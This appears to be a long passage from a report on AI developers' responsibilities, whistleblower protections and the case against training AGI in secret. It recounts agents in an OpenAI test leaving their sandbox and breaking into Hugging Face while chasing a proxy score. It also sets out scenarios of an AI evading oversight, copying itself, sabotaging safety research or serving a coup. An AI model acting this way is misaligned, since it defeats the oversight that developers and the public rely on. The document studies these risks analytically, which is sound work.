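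Strict liability is a more direct solution, because a developer that must pay for an accident whether or not it knew of the danger gains nothing by staying ignorant. It has a reason to find faults before they cause accidents. Weil's proposal keeps this advantage only if the extra damages depend on the size of the risk, not on evidence in the company's files that it knew of the danger.

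## What individual researchers owe: codes, refusal and whistleblowing

California is suing OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in, not the engineers who set up the tests or the on-call staff who let them continue. Those people may still have had their own duties, and one professional code comes close to describing their situation.

### A rule for unpredictable systems

The Code of Ethics of the Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society with roughly 100,000 members, asks for "extraordinary care" with machine learning (ACM, 2018). Under principle 2.5, if nobody can reliably predict a system's future risks, the people responsible must keep reassessing them as the system "evolves in use", or not deploy it. Since no developer can reliably predict everything a frontier model will do, this rule seems to apply to all such models. The people responsible must also report any problem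 that might lead to a major risk.

However, the word "deployed" leaves a large gap. It covers use by customers and arguably by the company's own staff, but not clearly training or testing, and the Hugging Face break-in happened during a test. Under Principle 3.1, professionals should explicitly consider the public good during research and testing, but the principle doesn't specify when they must stop.

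The code also requires employees who discover a danger to report it, and if their leaders do nothing, the employees may have to "blow the whistle". They may disclose confidential information when it is evidence that someone has broken the law, the organisation's rules or the code itself, but only to "appropriate authorities". ACM warns that misguided reports can do harm too. It doesn't say who the appropriate authorities are, and there has rarely been an obvious authority for a model inside a company.

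ACM wrote its code of ethics for everyone in computing, but only its members promise to follow it, and AI engineers don't have to join. Under the procedures ACM used in 2022, the penalties ranged from a letter of admonishment to expulsion, and an expelled member could keep working in the field.

Under those procedures, a complaint about the 27 June decision to let OpenAI's test continue would normally have to arrive within 180 days, by 24 December 2026. It would have to concern a particular ACM member, but OpenAI has not said who made the decision. ACM could also decline to consider the complaint because the matter is already in court.

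### What a licence adds

A doctor or structural engineer who loses their licence loses the right to practise. In 1981 two suspended walkways collapsed at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, killing 114 people. The steel fabricator had changed the design, which doubled the load on some connections, and the engineering firm approved the drawings without calculating whether the connections would hold. Missouri later revoked the licences of the project engineer and the engineer in charge. The engineer in charge had relied on others to check the details, but he was still held responsible because his seal was on the drawings.

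Software has almost nothing like this. American licensing boards introduced an exam for software engineers in 2013 and dropped it in 2019, after only 81 people had taken it. The ACM had opposed licensing in 1999, arguing that too little was known about how to make software reliable. That objection is even stronger for frontier AI, because licensing boards punish people for departing from accepted practice, and there is little accepted practice for containing an agent that hacks. Licensing modelled on engineering might also fail to cover tests inside AI companies, since many American states exempt engineers who work only on their employer's products.

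### Wiener's refusal and his warning

ACM leaves it to each professional's ethical judgement whether to take on a piece of work. The American mathematician Norbert Wiener, who had done military research during the Second World War, made such a decision in public. A scientist at an aircraft company later asked him for one of his wartime papers to use in a guided-missile project, and he refused in a letter published as *A Scientist Rebels* (Wiener, 1947). He wrote that Hiroshima and Nagasaki had shown that providing scientific information was "not a necessarily innocent act". He admitted that his protest was only "pro forma", because the company could get the paper from the government. But refusing let him raise the issue, and he published the letter so that other scientists could make their own decisions. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in a socialist newspaper, called the refusal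 honourable but of limited use.

Wiener also objected to wartime secrecy, which had restricted discussion even among scientists on the same project. He thought that continuing it in peacetime would lead to "the total irresponsibility of the scientist". He did not explain why, but people who see only a fragment of a project can hardly judge whether to take part in it. Joseph Rotblat's colleagues on the Manhattan Project, for instance, had no chance to weigh his reasons for leaving.

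By 1960 Wiener was worried about machines that learn. Draughts programs could already beat their programmers after 10 to 20 hours of training. In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Wiener (1960) argued that people may understand what such a machine is doing only long after it has finished. An off switch helps only if someone knows in time that they should use it. He imagined a bottle factory with a program that maximises output. Its owner goes bankrupt with a stock of unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

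If people can't correct a machine in time, they have to think carefully before they start it. Wiener wrote that they had better be sure the machine's purpose is the one they really want and "not merely a colorful imitation of it". OpenAI's agents were pursuing such an imitation, a score that was only a stand-in for skill. Staff could have stopped them at any time but did not realise they needed to. Faster monitoring would help, though perhaps less than it seems. The agents took more than 17,000 actions at Hugging Face in about two and a half days. At that average rate, they would take about 140 more in the 30 minutes that OpenAI now allows for an alarm.

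### Recklessness, negligence and autonomy

Wiener left refusal to each scientist's conscience. In *The Moral Responsibilities of Scientists (Tensions between Autonomy and Responsibility)* (2003), the philosopher Heather Douglas argues that scientists, like everyone else, have a duty not to be reckless or negligent. She takes her definitions from fellow philosopher Joel Feinberg. A reckless person knowingly creates an unreasonable risk, while a negligent person creates one unknowingly but should have known better. Someone who burns the brush off a field in a dry summer is negligent if they don't think about how to control the fire, and reckless if they recognise the danger and light it anyway.

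Some jobs reduce a person's ordinary duties. A defence lawyer need not report a client's past crimes, although Douglas thinks the rest of us should report crimes we learn about. But the lawyer's exemption is acceptable only because the justice system gives other people the job of uncovering crime. Douglas finds no equivalent arrangement in science. While research is under way, usually only the scientists understand it well enough to see what might go wrong, and they make some of their most important choices in methods and data that outsiders never see.

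Scientists could hand all of their responsibility to overseers only if the overseers followed the research at every stage and had the authority to change it. Douglas thinks this would destroy scientists' autonomy. Scientists can share some of the responsibility, as they do with the boards that review experiments on people, but they give up some freedom each time.

Many researchers at AI companies have already given up much of their autonomy to an employer, whose managers choose the projects and set the deadlines. A manager who takes a decision away from a researcher should also take on responsibility for it, but someone whose main job is to ship a product on time is not the kind of overseer Douglas had in mind. Researchers can therefore lose their autonomy without anyone else taking on the job of considering the harm their work might cause.

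Douglas expects it to be fairly easy to establish what a scientist should have foreseen, because scientists discuss the risks of their work with one another and in journals. This is harder when the work is secret. If the only discussion took place in a company's internal chat, outsiders may never learn which dangers competent colleagues had raised.

### What experts owe

A further argument is that people who can see a danger best owe more than others. Suppose an airline passenger who is an aircraft mechanic notices a crack in the wing. She ought to tell the crew, even though she didn't cause the crack, but her knowledge doesn't oblige her to land the plane. The passenger beside her has no duty to tell them because he can't tell a crack from a scratch.

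An AI researcher's duty to warn depends mainly on what they know, while a duty to stop the work depends on whether they have the power to stop it. A junior engineer who spots an agent outside its sandbox should report it clearly to somebody who can act on it, and an executive who receives the report should decide whether to stop the work.

Expertise is an imperfect guide, because experts may have a stake in the answer or change their minds, as most of the scientists behind the mirror-life warning did. This is a reason for experts to explain their evidence when they give a warning, so that others can check it, but not a reason to keep quiet until they are certain.

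### "Someone else will build it"

Wiener accepted part of this excuse. In *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948), he wrote that scientists who suppressed the new technology of automatic control would only leave it to "the most irresponsible and most venal of our engineers". He thought they should explain the technology to the public and work in fields far from war. He had tried to warn American trade unions about automation, but the one or two leaders who listened could not take the matter further.

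In 2018, several thousand Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google let the contract lapse in response, but the military still got its software because another company, Palantir, reportedly took over the work.

The philosopher Bernard Williams gave the best-known example of this problem in 1973. George, an unemployed chemist, can get a job in a laboratory that develops chemical and biological weapons. He opposes such weapons, but if he turns the job down, a more enthusiastic chemist will take it. Williams thought that if a theory implies George obviously ought to accept, it leaves something out, because people have a special responsibility for what they do themselves.

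Frontier researchers are harder to replace than George, so one who refuses can at least delay a company. Staying can also be reasonable, because a careful person may do the job better than their replacement would. But this depends on how much influence they have. Someone whose objections have never changed a decision is probably not making the project much safer by staying.

Even if George should take the job, he has no excuse for doing it carelessly. A researcher may be justified in joining a project because someone else would have built the model anyway, but that can't justify running the model without a monitor.

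### "I only wrote one part"

Tricia Griffin, an ethicist who interviewed AI developers for her doctorate, says that hundreds of people may contribute to one AI product. In Maastricht University's *AI's moral architects*, she says this doesn't absolve them, because "it is always individual developers who execute the work." She adds that nobody really holds them to account for their choices, so they have little reason to take themselves seriously as moral actors.

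An engineer who sees only one component can't assess the whole system, and isn't to blame for not knowing about the rest if the company has kept it from them. But they can still report what they know about their own part and check that somebody has understood it. At OpenAI, what the on-call staff knew about the agents' message board never properly reached the leaders of the July response, although passing it on didn't require understanding the whole system.

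In *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Buddeberg (2026) observes that the debate about AI has focused on who is liable for an action, and to some extent on who must justify it, more than on who has a duty of care. When there are many contributors, it is more useful to settle who has the duty of care, because a company can assign that duty before anything goes wrong.

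### "Ethics is management's job"

This excuse relies on a division of moral labour, in which researchers make discoveries and other people decide how to use them. Another philosopher, Thomas Douglas (2014), argues that this division can support only a very weak version of the view that scientists may ignore how others will use their work. Heather Douglas's example of the defence lawyer suggests why. The lawyer can leave the investigation to the police because the police are actually investigating.

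Two OpenAI employees warned executives months before the break-in that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models in testing, according to a letter of 29 October from 20 Democratic members of the US House of Representatives. The executives reportedly replied that the tests had to move fast so that the models could ship on time. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes the letter, which cites The New York Times for the warning.

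If that is right, it is some of the strongest evidence that the harm was foreseeable. OpenAI's chief scientist had explained the missing monitoring by saying the company underestimated the model, but staff had told executives which precaution was missing. On the day of the letter, OpenAI said that when it replayed the incident, its new monitors flagged the breach more than 30 hours in advance. The warnings could also matter in court, because punitive damages in California depend partly on what senior people knew.

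The two employees had told people with the power to act, so the executives bear most of the blame for what followed. Under ACM's code, the employees might still have had to report the problem outside the company. That is a lot to ask of someone who could lose their job and has no obvious authority to report to.

### How much say engineers have

Interviews suggest that many AI engineers have limited influence. *The Ethical Agency of AI Developers* is based on interviews with 40 developers, and its main themes include their power to act ethically and the effect of their workplace. Griffin (2024), in *The ethical wisdom of AI developers*, lists obstacles to good judgement, including a fixation on innovation, narrowly technical work, little time for reflection, and rewards for profit and prestige. *Excuses, excuses* similarly concludes that developers are central to the business of AI but marginal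 as moral agents.

These studies cover AI developers in general, but staff at frontier companies may have more power. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave unless he returned. He was back within days. The threat worked because nearly everyone joined in, and a planned share sale gave many of them a financial reason to want him back, an advantage that safety concerns seldom have.

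*OpenAI and Anthropic Are Facing Pressure From Within* (International Business Times, 2026) reported in October that researchers wanted a bigger say on safety, and that employees of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had joined public campaigns to influence policy.

### The Right to Warn letter

Until May 2024, OpenAI asked departing employees to promise never to criticise the company, and those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who later founded the AI Futures Project, refused to sign. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) reports that he put nearly $2 million at risk. OpenAI dropped the requirement after press coverage.

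That June, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report illegal conduct, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop enforcing agreements that forbade criticism over risks, and to let staff raise concerns anonymously with the board, regulators and an independent expert body. They also asked for protection for staff who went public after other routes had failed.

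Companies can reasonably object to the last request, since an honest employee could misjudge a danger and publish something that helps an attacker. The objection applies much less to confidential reports to a regulator. Companies with this concern also have a reason to make their internal channels work, because employees would then have less cause to go to the press.

### What the law protects

California's SB 53 included protection for some AI whistleblowers. In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley introduced a broader federal bill, the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, and in June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly identical rules as an amendment to the annual defence bill.

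| | California's SB 53 | The federal proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Status | In force since January 2026 | Not law as of August 2026 |
| Who has protection | Employees whose work is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents | AI employees, and contractors too under the 2026 amendment |
| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's own rules for developers | A substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security, or a violation of law |
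| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, or certain people inside the company | People inside the company or the government |

SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Its whistleblower protections do not cover contractors or most ordinary engineers. Those engineers must rely on an older California law that protects employees who report suspected illegality. SB 53 also does not protect anyone for talking to a journalist or an outside safety group. It does require large developers to offer an anonymous internal reporting channel and to give monthly updates to anyone who uses it.

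Suppose an OpenAI engineer learned in June that agents were leaving their sandbox and wanted to tell the attorney general. SB 53's whistleblower rules would apply only if the engineer's job involved safety incidents and the engineer had reasonable cause to believe either that the agents' behaviour pointed to a danger on that scale or that OpenAI had broken the law's other rules. The break-in killed nobody and seems to have cost far less than $1 billion.

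The engineer would have a much better case under the federal proposals. Sayidali and colleagues, who campaign for stronger protection, note that federal law has used the "substantial and specific" standard for government employees for decades, and that courts have not read it as requiring a catastrophe. The proposals would also stop companies from forcing these disputes into private arbitration.

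### Dismissals and resignations in 2026

In January 2026 OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about children's safety. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and accused her of discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that it is very hard to prove such a dismissal is retaliation. In February, Barrett (2026) reported in *AI safety shake-up* that safety researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly resigned within days of each other and warned of the risks.

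Around the start of October OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Constantin, the company had reportedly checked their personal phones and found that they had used disappearing messages with Ryan Greenblatt, then a researcher at Redwood Research, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face break-in.

OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", and denied dismissing them for raising safety concerns. The three say they never gave confidential information to outsiders. *The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch 2026, with Alex Turner and Amber Scorah) adds that Korbak had been a contact for one of the outside evaluators. Wang said she had accidentally opened an executive's email because of an IT error and reported it within minutes. Balesni said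 OpenAI told him it no longer trusted him because he was "speaking too much to third party safety organizations".

Koch and his co-authors, who say they help AI whistleblowers speak out, side with the researchers. Outsiders can't tell who is right, and if the messages no longer exist, the best evidence may be lost. The House members asked OpenAI what the three had shared, with whom, and why it was a reason to dismiss them.

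SB 53 would probably not help the researchers in either version of events. If they did pass information to an outside safety group, the law doesn't cover that recipient. If they passed on nothing, they would have to identify another report, perhaps an internal one, that led to their dismissal. The case could easily discourage other employees from talking to evaluators, including those their own company has invited in. OpenAI could reduce that fear by publishing what its staff may tell an outside investigator without asking permission.

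## The 2025 argument against training AGI in secret

In an April 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project, Daniel Kokotajlo argued that training artificial general intelligence (AGI) in secret would be both unsafe and unethical. He defined AGI as an AI at least as good as the best humans at every cognitive task. He proposed that AI researchers should be free to criticise their employers' safety decisions in public. Kokotajlo himself refused to sign an agreement with OpenAI never to criticise the company.

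### The steps of the argument

1. A company may well train AGI before 2030.
2. Unless something changes, the company will keep it secret for months, and will meanwhile use it to build stronger systems.
3. A few dozen people will have the job of making the AI trustworthy and finding out whether it is. A similarly small group of executives and government officials will decide which of their worries to take seriously.
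4. These people will probably end up trusting an AI whose goals are misaligned.
5. If the AI turns out to be aligned after all, the same people will have unprecedented power over everyone else.

The essay therefore makes two arguments, one about people losing control of an AI and one about how they might use an AI they control. Either could be right even if the other is wrong, because honest executives could misjudge a dangerous model, and a model that follows orders would greatly help executives who are dishonest. Better alignment research would make losing control less likely, but it would also give a company's leaders a more reliable tool.

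### Could a company keep AGI secret?

Both arguments start from forecasts. Stix and colleagues collected AI companies' predictions of when AGI would arrive, which ranged from 2026 to 2030. The companies may predict early dates to impress investors, but they have also seen models that nobody else has. If AGI took decades longer, Kokotajlo's worry would still make sense, but governments would have far more time to make rules.

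Kokotajlo guessed that three to nine months typically pass between a company first having a new capability and announcing it. The examples Stix and colleagues found are roughly consistent with this. They cite GPT-4, which OpenAI had for six months before releasing it, and an Anthropic employee who said the company had a model as capable as ChatGPT in May 2022, six months before ChatGPT came out. OpenAI also finished Voice Engine, a model that imitates people's voices, in late 2022 and kept it from the public until early 2024. These are only the cases that somebody chose to reveal, so they can't show what is typical.

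He expected companies to keep AGI secret for longer than that. Their leaders would fear a public backlash, competitors speeding up, and a government shutting them down. Secrecy would also depend on fewer people, because the AI would be doing much of the research. Unlike the Google employees who made Project Maven public, it would not resign or contact a journalist.

Kokotajlo's argument requires only that a company could hide how good its newest model is for half a year, which seems quite feasible. A data centre looks much the same from outside whether it is serving customers or running a secret research project. Hiding a whole AI company is close to impossible, because it needs billions of dollars from investors, who like to see a product, and nobody can hide a large data centre. Kokotajlo also grants that AGI would be hard to conceal if training it required millions of conversations with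 customers.

He also predicted that the company would tell the White House. A President who first learned of the project from a whistleblower might stop it. A President who already knew about it, and had been told that it must stay out of Chinese hands, would be more likely to regard the whistleblower as a traitor. This is speculation about people's motives, but it points to a weakness in relying on the government as a check, because the few officials who know about a secret project may be the ones with the most reason to protect it.

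### How a small group could misjudge an AGI

Developers can find and fix ordinary alignment failures one at a time, but some failures lead an AI to stop developers from noticing and fixing the problem. Kokotajlo argues that one such hidden failure could be catastrophic once the AI is more capable than the staff and has wide access to the company's systems. He expects at least a few of these failures if companies develop AGI in a hurry and leave much of the work to AI.

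He compares AGI with SpaceX's Starship to show how little anyone can predict. SpaceX's engineers have well-tested laws of physics and detailed simulations, and their rockets still blew up. Researchers have no comparable laws relating a model's training to the goals it ends up with. The comparison is a little unfair, because SpaceX launches prototypes expecting to lose some of them. But this difference also helps his case, since a company might not get a second attempt with an AGI that had learned to hide its goals.

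Kokotajlo imagines the choices that the few people in charge would face. For instance, they might be able to retrain a model so that staff could read its reasoning, but this would take time and money and make the model somewhat less capable. They would have to decide whether methods they had already approved were good enough, and would have a strong incentive to say yes.

He roughly estimated a 15% chance of what seems to be full alignment. His odds for the outcomes add up to only 95%, and the largest, 35%, is for a "Type 0" that his list never defines. The figures show that he was pessimistic, but they are not much use as estimates.

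The Hugging Face break-in is mixed evidence for this part of the argument. Outside investigators corrected OpenAI's account of why its agents had attacked, which suggests that insiders miss things. But people at OpenAI had seen most of the warning signs, and the company failed to pass them on or act on them. More outsiders would not have fixed that failure, although some of them might have made the warnings harder to ignore.

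Stix and colleagues describe how an AI might escape control inside a company. The company tells it to improve AI research, and it does so well that staff give it more computing power and less supervision. It then runs into obstacles such as ethics reviews, legal checks and people who want to change its instructions. When it quietly gets round one of these, its results improve, so training rewards the evasion. In time it habitually acquires resources and avoids oversight, and it may make hidden copies of itself or sabotage safety research. Nobody has seen this happen from start to finish, but OpenAI later found examples in its own records of training rewarding a workaround.

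They also worry about recursive self-improvement, the use of AI models to develop more capable successors. By one estimate, algorithms improve enough each year to reach the same performance with a third of the computing power. Stix and colleagues suppose that an AI raises this yearly factor from 3 to 9. The time *t*, in years, that it takes to make an old year's worth of progress is then given by

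9^*t* = 3, so *t* = ½.

A year's progress would therefore take six months. They call this tripling the rate of progress, but the improvements compound, so raising the yearly factor from 3 to 9 only doubles the speed. Tripling the speed would raise the factor to 3³, or 27, and a year's progress would take four months. Even at double speed, a company that kept its work secret for nine months would be hiding 18 months of progress at the old pace. Regulators who judged the state of AI by the products on sale would badly underestimate it.

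### What the group could do with an obedient AGI

Kokotajlo hopes that the people in charge of an aligned AGI would share their power democratically, but he doesn't want to depend on it. They could train the AI to help them take over the US government. If they had made reckless decisions along the way and feared that giving up power would lead to prosecution, they might also be tempted to ask the AI how to avoid a trial, and it would probably give them good advice.

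The same month, the research nonprofit Forethought published a longer study of this danger, "AI-Enabled Coups" by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar. People who plan a coup have always needed soldiers and officials, any of whom might refuse or inform on them. Davidson and colleagues argue that AI could remove this obstacle in several ways. Leaders could replace staff with AI workers that are loyal to them personally. Someone could build a hidden loyalty into a system that others trust, such as one that an army later buys. Or a few people could have sole access to AI that can plan strategy, hack or design weapons at a superhuman level.

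Secrecy makes hidden loyalties and exclusive access much easier, but a president could openly replace soldiers with obedient machines, so publishing information about models would address only part of the danger. Davidson and colleagues also recommend checking AI systems for secret loyalties, training them to refuse to help with a coup whoever asks, and giving several independent groups access to the most powerful capabilities.

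Stix and colleagues tell a similar story in which an executive and a few trusted researchers have unrestricted access to the company's next model. They use it harmlessly at first, then increasingly to serve their own interests. Unlike ordinary corporate wrongdoing, this might not require intermediaries or leave paperwork.

None of these writers has shown that such a coup is likely. The risk depends largely on how far ahead one company gets. If AI is advancing at an ordinary pace, a company with a three-month lead can't overpower anybody, because its rivals will soon have the same abilities. That lead would be decisive only if AI had begun to improve itself very quickly, which is also a prediction.

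The two dangers also differ in who needs to be told. A few hundred vetted experts could look for signs of misalignment without the public hearing anything. Telling only those experts would do much less to prevent an abuse of power, particularly if the government chose them and was in on the secret.

### Why Kokotajlo changed his mind

Kokotajlo used to oppose openness. He expected it to cause an intense race, which somebody would win by neglecting safety or by using AGI to seize power. He thought the best protection was for good people to build AGI first.

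By 2025 he thought the race was happening anyway. If rivals are already going as fast as they can, an announcement can't speed them up much. He also expected the Chinese government to find out about a secret American project, as Stalin had found out about the Manhattan Project before most of Congress did. He no longer trusted good people to be a safeguard, because he thought events would be chaotic enough to tempt them too.

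He also decided that he had been thinking about openness too crudely, as a choice between publishing a model's weights and hiding everything. He now wanted the public to know what the newest systems could do and how companies were making the hard decisions about them. He wanted outside scientists to be able to study the models without terrorists being able to get the weights.

### What he wanted companies to do

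Kokotajlo was less sure of his recommendations than of his diagnosis. He suggested that companies commit to them voluntarily and that governments require them.

- Chief executives should promise in public not to train AGI in secret, even if they could.
- Once a model passes a set score on agreed tests, its developer should publish its best internal results on every capability it tracks.
- At least 10,000 outside researchers should have monitored access to every model the company is still using internally, so that they can look for faults and work on alignment.
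- The company should publish a safety case, which is a written, evidence-based argument that a system is safe enough for a stated use, and keep it up to date. Employees should be free to criticise it in public without having their posts approved first.

He estimated that this would increase the brainpower devoted to checking the models by a factor of 10 to 1,000. If 50 people would otherwise do the work, adding 10,000 outsiders would increase the number of people about 200-fold, though most of the outsiders would be part-time and know less about the model. Outsiders would get information and could argue, but he admitted that the same small group would still make the decisions.

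Letting employees post freely about a safety case may be the hardest of these for a company to accept. In 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in a dispute that involved their contact with outsiders.

Kokotajlo had already made a milder proposal with Dean Ball, then a policy analyst at the Mercatus Center, a research institute in Virginia. The two disagreed about SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in September 2024. The next month, they set out what they agreed on in *4 Ways to Advance Transparency in Frontier AI Development* (2024), published in TIME.

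Developers would tell the public when they first observed a major new capability, without explaining how they had achieved it. The federal AI Safety Institute could make the announcement without naming the company. Developers would also publish the goals and principles they train their models to follow, so users could tell faults from intended behaviour. They would publish their safety cases, with sensitive parts removed, for comment but not for official approval. Employees who reported lawbreaking or extreme risks would have legal protection modelled on the vetoed bill.

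Each developer would use its own safety plan to judge whether a capability was major, so a company with a vague plan would have little to announce. On the other hand, Ball, an analyst wary of regulation, could support these measures, and he later worked in the White House.

*AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, published in July 2026, goes much further and recommends making nearly all frontier research public. The plan is set in a scenario where the United States and China have agreed to slow AI down and need to check on each other.

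| What outsiders would get | Ball and Kokotajlo, 2024 | Kokotajlo, 2025 | *AI 2040 Transparency Plan*, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | News of each major new one | Best internal scores, past a threshold | Nearly all results as they appear |
| Safety case | Published with redactions | Published, with open criticism by staff | Published with most of the research behind it |
| Use of internal models | Not proposed | At least 10,000 monitored researchers | Anyone who buys computing time in the research data centres |
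| Algorithms | Not proposed | Not proposed | Nearly all |
| Weights | No | No | No |

To protect the weights, the plan would limit the data leaving a research centre to about one megabyte per second and publish a copy of everything that left. At that rate, a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days to copy out. Its proponents, who say they are not security experts, admit that secret projects elsewhere would learn from the published algorithms. They guess very roughly that about 67% of algorithmic progress would leak, compared with 47% if auditors released only filtered reports and 14% if researchers stayed locked inside the site. If these guesses are even roughly right, a great deal would still leak without full openness.

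### Permission before sale

In other industries, regulation starts before a product goes on sale. Stix and colleagues looked at American rules for dangerous germs and toxins, new chemicals and new pesticides.

A laboratory needs a federal certificate before it can possess the most dangerous germs, and has to submit plans for security, safety and accidents. A manufacturer that wants to try out a new chemical on a few customers must persuade the Environmental Protection Agency that the trial poses no unreasonable risk, and must state how much it will make and how many people will be exposed. Pesticide makers need a permit for field tests, and must provide the results of earlier toxicity tests.

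Stix and colleagues want AI companies to adopt some of the same practices. A team inside the company would test each model before staff could use it. An independent board would then decide whether to allow this, who would have access and for what purpose. Companies would share the results with selected outsiders, including the government.

These precedents show that the private use of a dangerous product can still be a public concern, but they don't settle how a regulator would judge an AI. Toxicologists have standard ways to find out whether a pesticide kills fish, but nobody has an equally reliable test for whether a model is behaving well because it detects that it is being observed. The precedents also support telling a regulator more strongly than telling the public, since a pesticide maker doesn't have to let large numbers of outsiders experiment with its new compound.

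### Would disclosure make the race more dangerous?

Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, examined this question in 2017, when most leading AI developers still published much of their research. In *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, he worried mainly that sharing code and scientific ideas would narrow the gaps between competitors. A developer with a comfortable lead can stop to fix a safety problem, but if its rivals are close behind, any delay may lose it the race.

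Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2016), in *Racing to the precipice*, had already modelled such a race. Each team has a level of skill and chooses a level of safety, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI doesn't cause a disaster if the team wins. Caution slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus *s* wins. Another number, *e*, measures how much a team minds losing, from 0, where a rival's safe victory is as good as its own, to 1, where it is as bad as a disaster.

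Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's skill, and the leader is ahead by Δ. To overtake, the follower has to reduce its own safety to just under *s* − Δ, where *s* is the leader's safety. It prefers this to losing if

*s* − Δ > *s*(1 − *e*), which simplifies to *s* > Δ/*e*.

The leader can therefore raise its safety level only to Δ/*e* before its rival has a reason to overtake. With a lead of 0.2 and *e* = 0.5, its safety level is 0.4, so the chance of disaster is 60%. With a lead of 0.5, it could be completely safe. Armstrong and colleagues found that disaster becomes more likely the more the teams know about one another's capabilities, and even about their own. A public list of internal test scores would give them that knowledge.

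Kokotajlo replies that rivals are already racing as fast as they can and will find out anyway. This is an empirical guess, more convincing about China than about other American companies, which have no intelligence service. A competitor could learn from a published score that a method works, and use the score to help persuade investors to fund a faster attempt.

A better reply is that the model leaves out governments, which could impose a minimum level of safety on both teams, and outsiders, who could find faults for them. The main purpose of telling the public is to make such regulation and outside scrutiny possible. It's also doubtful that secrecy would make real companies relax, since ignorance of the German programme did not slow the Manhattan Project.

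The 2026 plan argues that full openness would weaken the race, because no company would gain much from discovering a better algorithm if everyone could read about it the same day. That seems right about the incentive to invent, but the plan also relies on governments to limit the pace. Without that limit, a company could take everyone else's ideas and win by buying more computers.

Bostrom thought openness about safety methods and a project's goals was probably good, and he favoured letting outsiders help with safety and supervise an organisation's plans. He would have had no obvious reason to object to a published safety case. He was less sure that openness about capabilities was good, because he said it could "possibly" make the race tighter. He also pointed out that the answer may depend on whose welfare counts. People alive today could die before AI's benefits arrive, so they lose a lot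 from delay. Future generations lose little from delay but would lose everything if humanity went extinct.

### Theft and misuse

Kokotajlo agrees with defenders of secrecy that companies must protect their weights. His proposal to give outside researchers access is more exposed to misuse. Even if each of the 10,000 researchers had only a 1 in 10,000 chance per year of letting a criminal use their account, there would be about a 63% chance of at least one such case each year. A company should expect some abuse and plan to keep the damage small, for example by limiting how much each researcher can do and having people read a sample of the records. These precautions would probably catch someone designing a virus over several weeks, but they would be less useful against a rival that wanted a few thousand good answers to train its own model on.

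Revealing that a powerful model exists also shows thieves where to look. Kokotajlo thinks project leaders and governments exaggerate this risk, since the most capable foreign spies will already know. Criminals with fewer resources, though, might well learn something from an announcement. But keeping a model secret doesn't make it secure. Transformer's *We need to know what’s happening with AI* reported in 2025 that Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, had found no plan at Anthropic to reach the security AGI would need by 2026, the year its chief executive expected AGI to arrive. A company in that position could hide its model from the public and still lose it to a foreign state.

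### MIRI's policy of silence

In November 2018 the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian nonprofit that studied how to make advanced AI safe, stopped publishing most of its results. Its executive director, Nate Soares, explained in the *2018 Update* that staff would keep findings inside the organisation unless they explicitly decided to release them, usually because they expected a specific safety benefit.

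Soares's main reason was that nobody can tell early on whether an idea about safety will also help people build more powerful AI. He compared interval arithmetic with probability theory. Interval arithmetic replaces each number in a calculation with an upper and a lower bound, which guards against rounding errors but never makes a computer faster. Researchers could publish a safety idea like that without worrying. Probability theory had no obvious connection with recognising pictures of cats, yet it was central to the discovery of machine learning. It might take years to find out which of the two a new idea resembles.

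He also said that worrying about publication made researchers flinch from their own ideas. When MIRI held closed meetings, where people understood that the discussions would stay private, they reported that they could think more freely.

Soares acknowledged that the policy would make it harder to work with outside researchers on the same problems. Jack Clark, then OpenAI's policy director, said in Axios' *Breaking with tradition, AI research group goes radio silent* (2018) that the policy was useful partly because it would generate data about the consequences. OpenAI had already predicted in its charter that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less.

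Little data emerged. In 2020 MIRI announced that the research had gone more slowly than its leaders had hoped, and by the time of its *MIRI 2024 Mission and Strategy Update* it had turned to policy and public communication. Outsiders can't tell whether secrecy contributed to the slow progress, because most of the work remains unpublished.

MIRI's reasons apply best to unfinished ideas, which can't hurt anyone while they are only written down. They are a fair objection to the 2026 plan's recommendation to publish every algorithm, but they don't justify hiding an AGI that is already running, because it exposes people outside the project to danger even if they don't know about it.

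### Safe Superintelligence

Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, founded Safe Superintelligence with two colleagues in June 2024. The company planned to release nothing until it had built superintelligence, an AI far more capable than any human. The founders called it a "straight-shot" laboratory with "one goal and one product". Stix and colleagues infer that any earlier system, including one that people might call AGI, would very likely stay inside the company.

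The founders argued that having no other products would protect their safety work from short-term commercial pressure. The events at OpenAI give this some support, since executives there reportedly answered a warning about poor monitoring by citing the release schedule. A laboratory with no products to release couldn't give that reason, though its investors and rivals could still put pressure on it.

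A company training AGI in secret would also have no customers to notice what its own tests missed, as ChatGPT's users did with GPT-4o's flattery. If the company succeeded, outsiders might not learn of its superintelligence until it was too late to do much about it, which is the situation Kokotajlo fears most.

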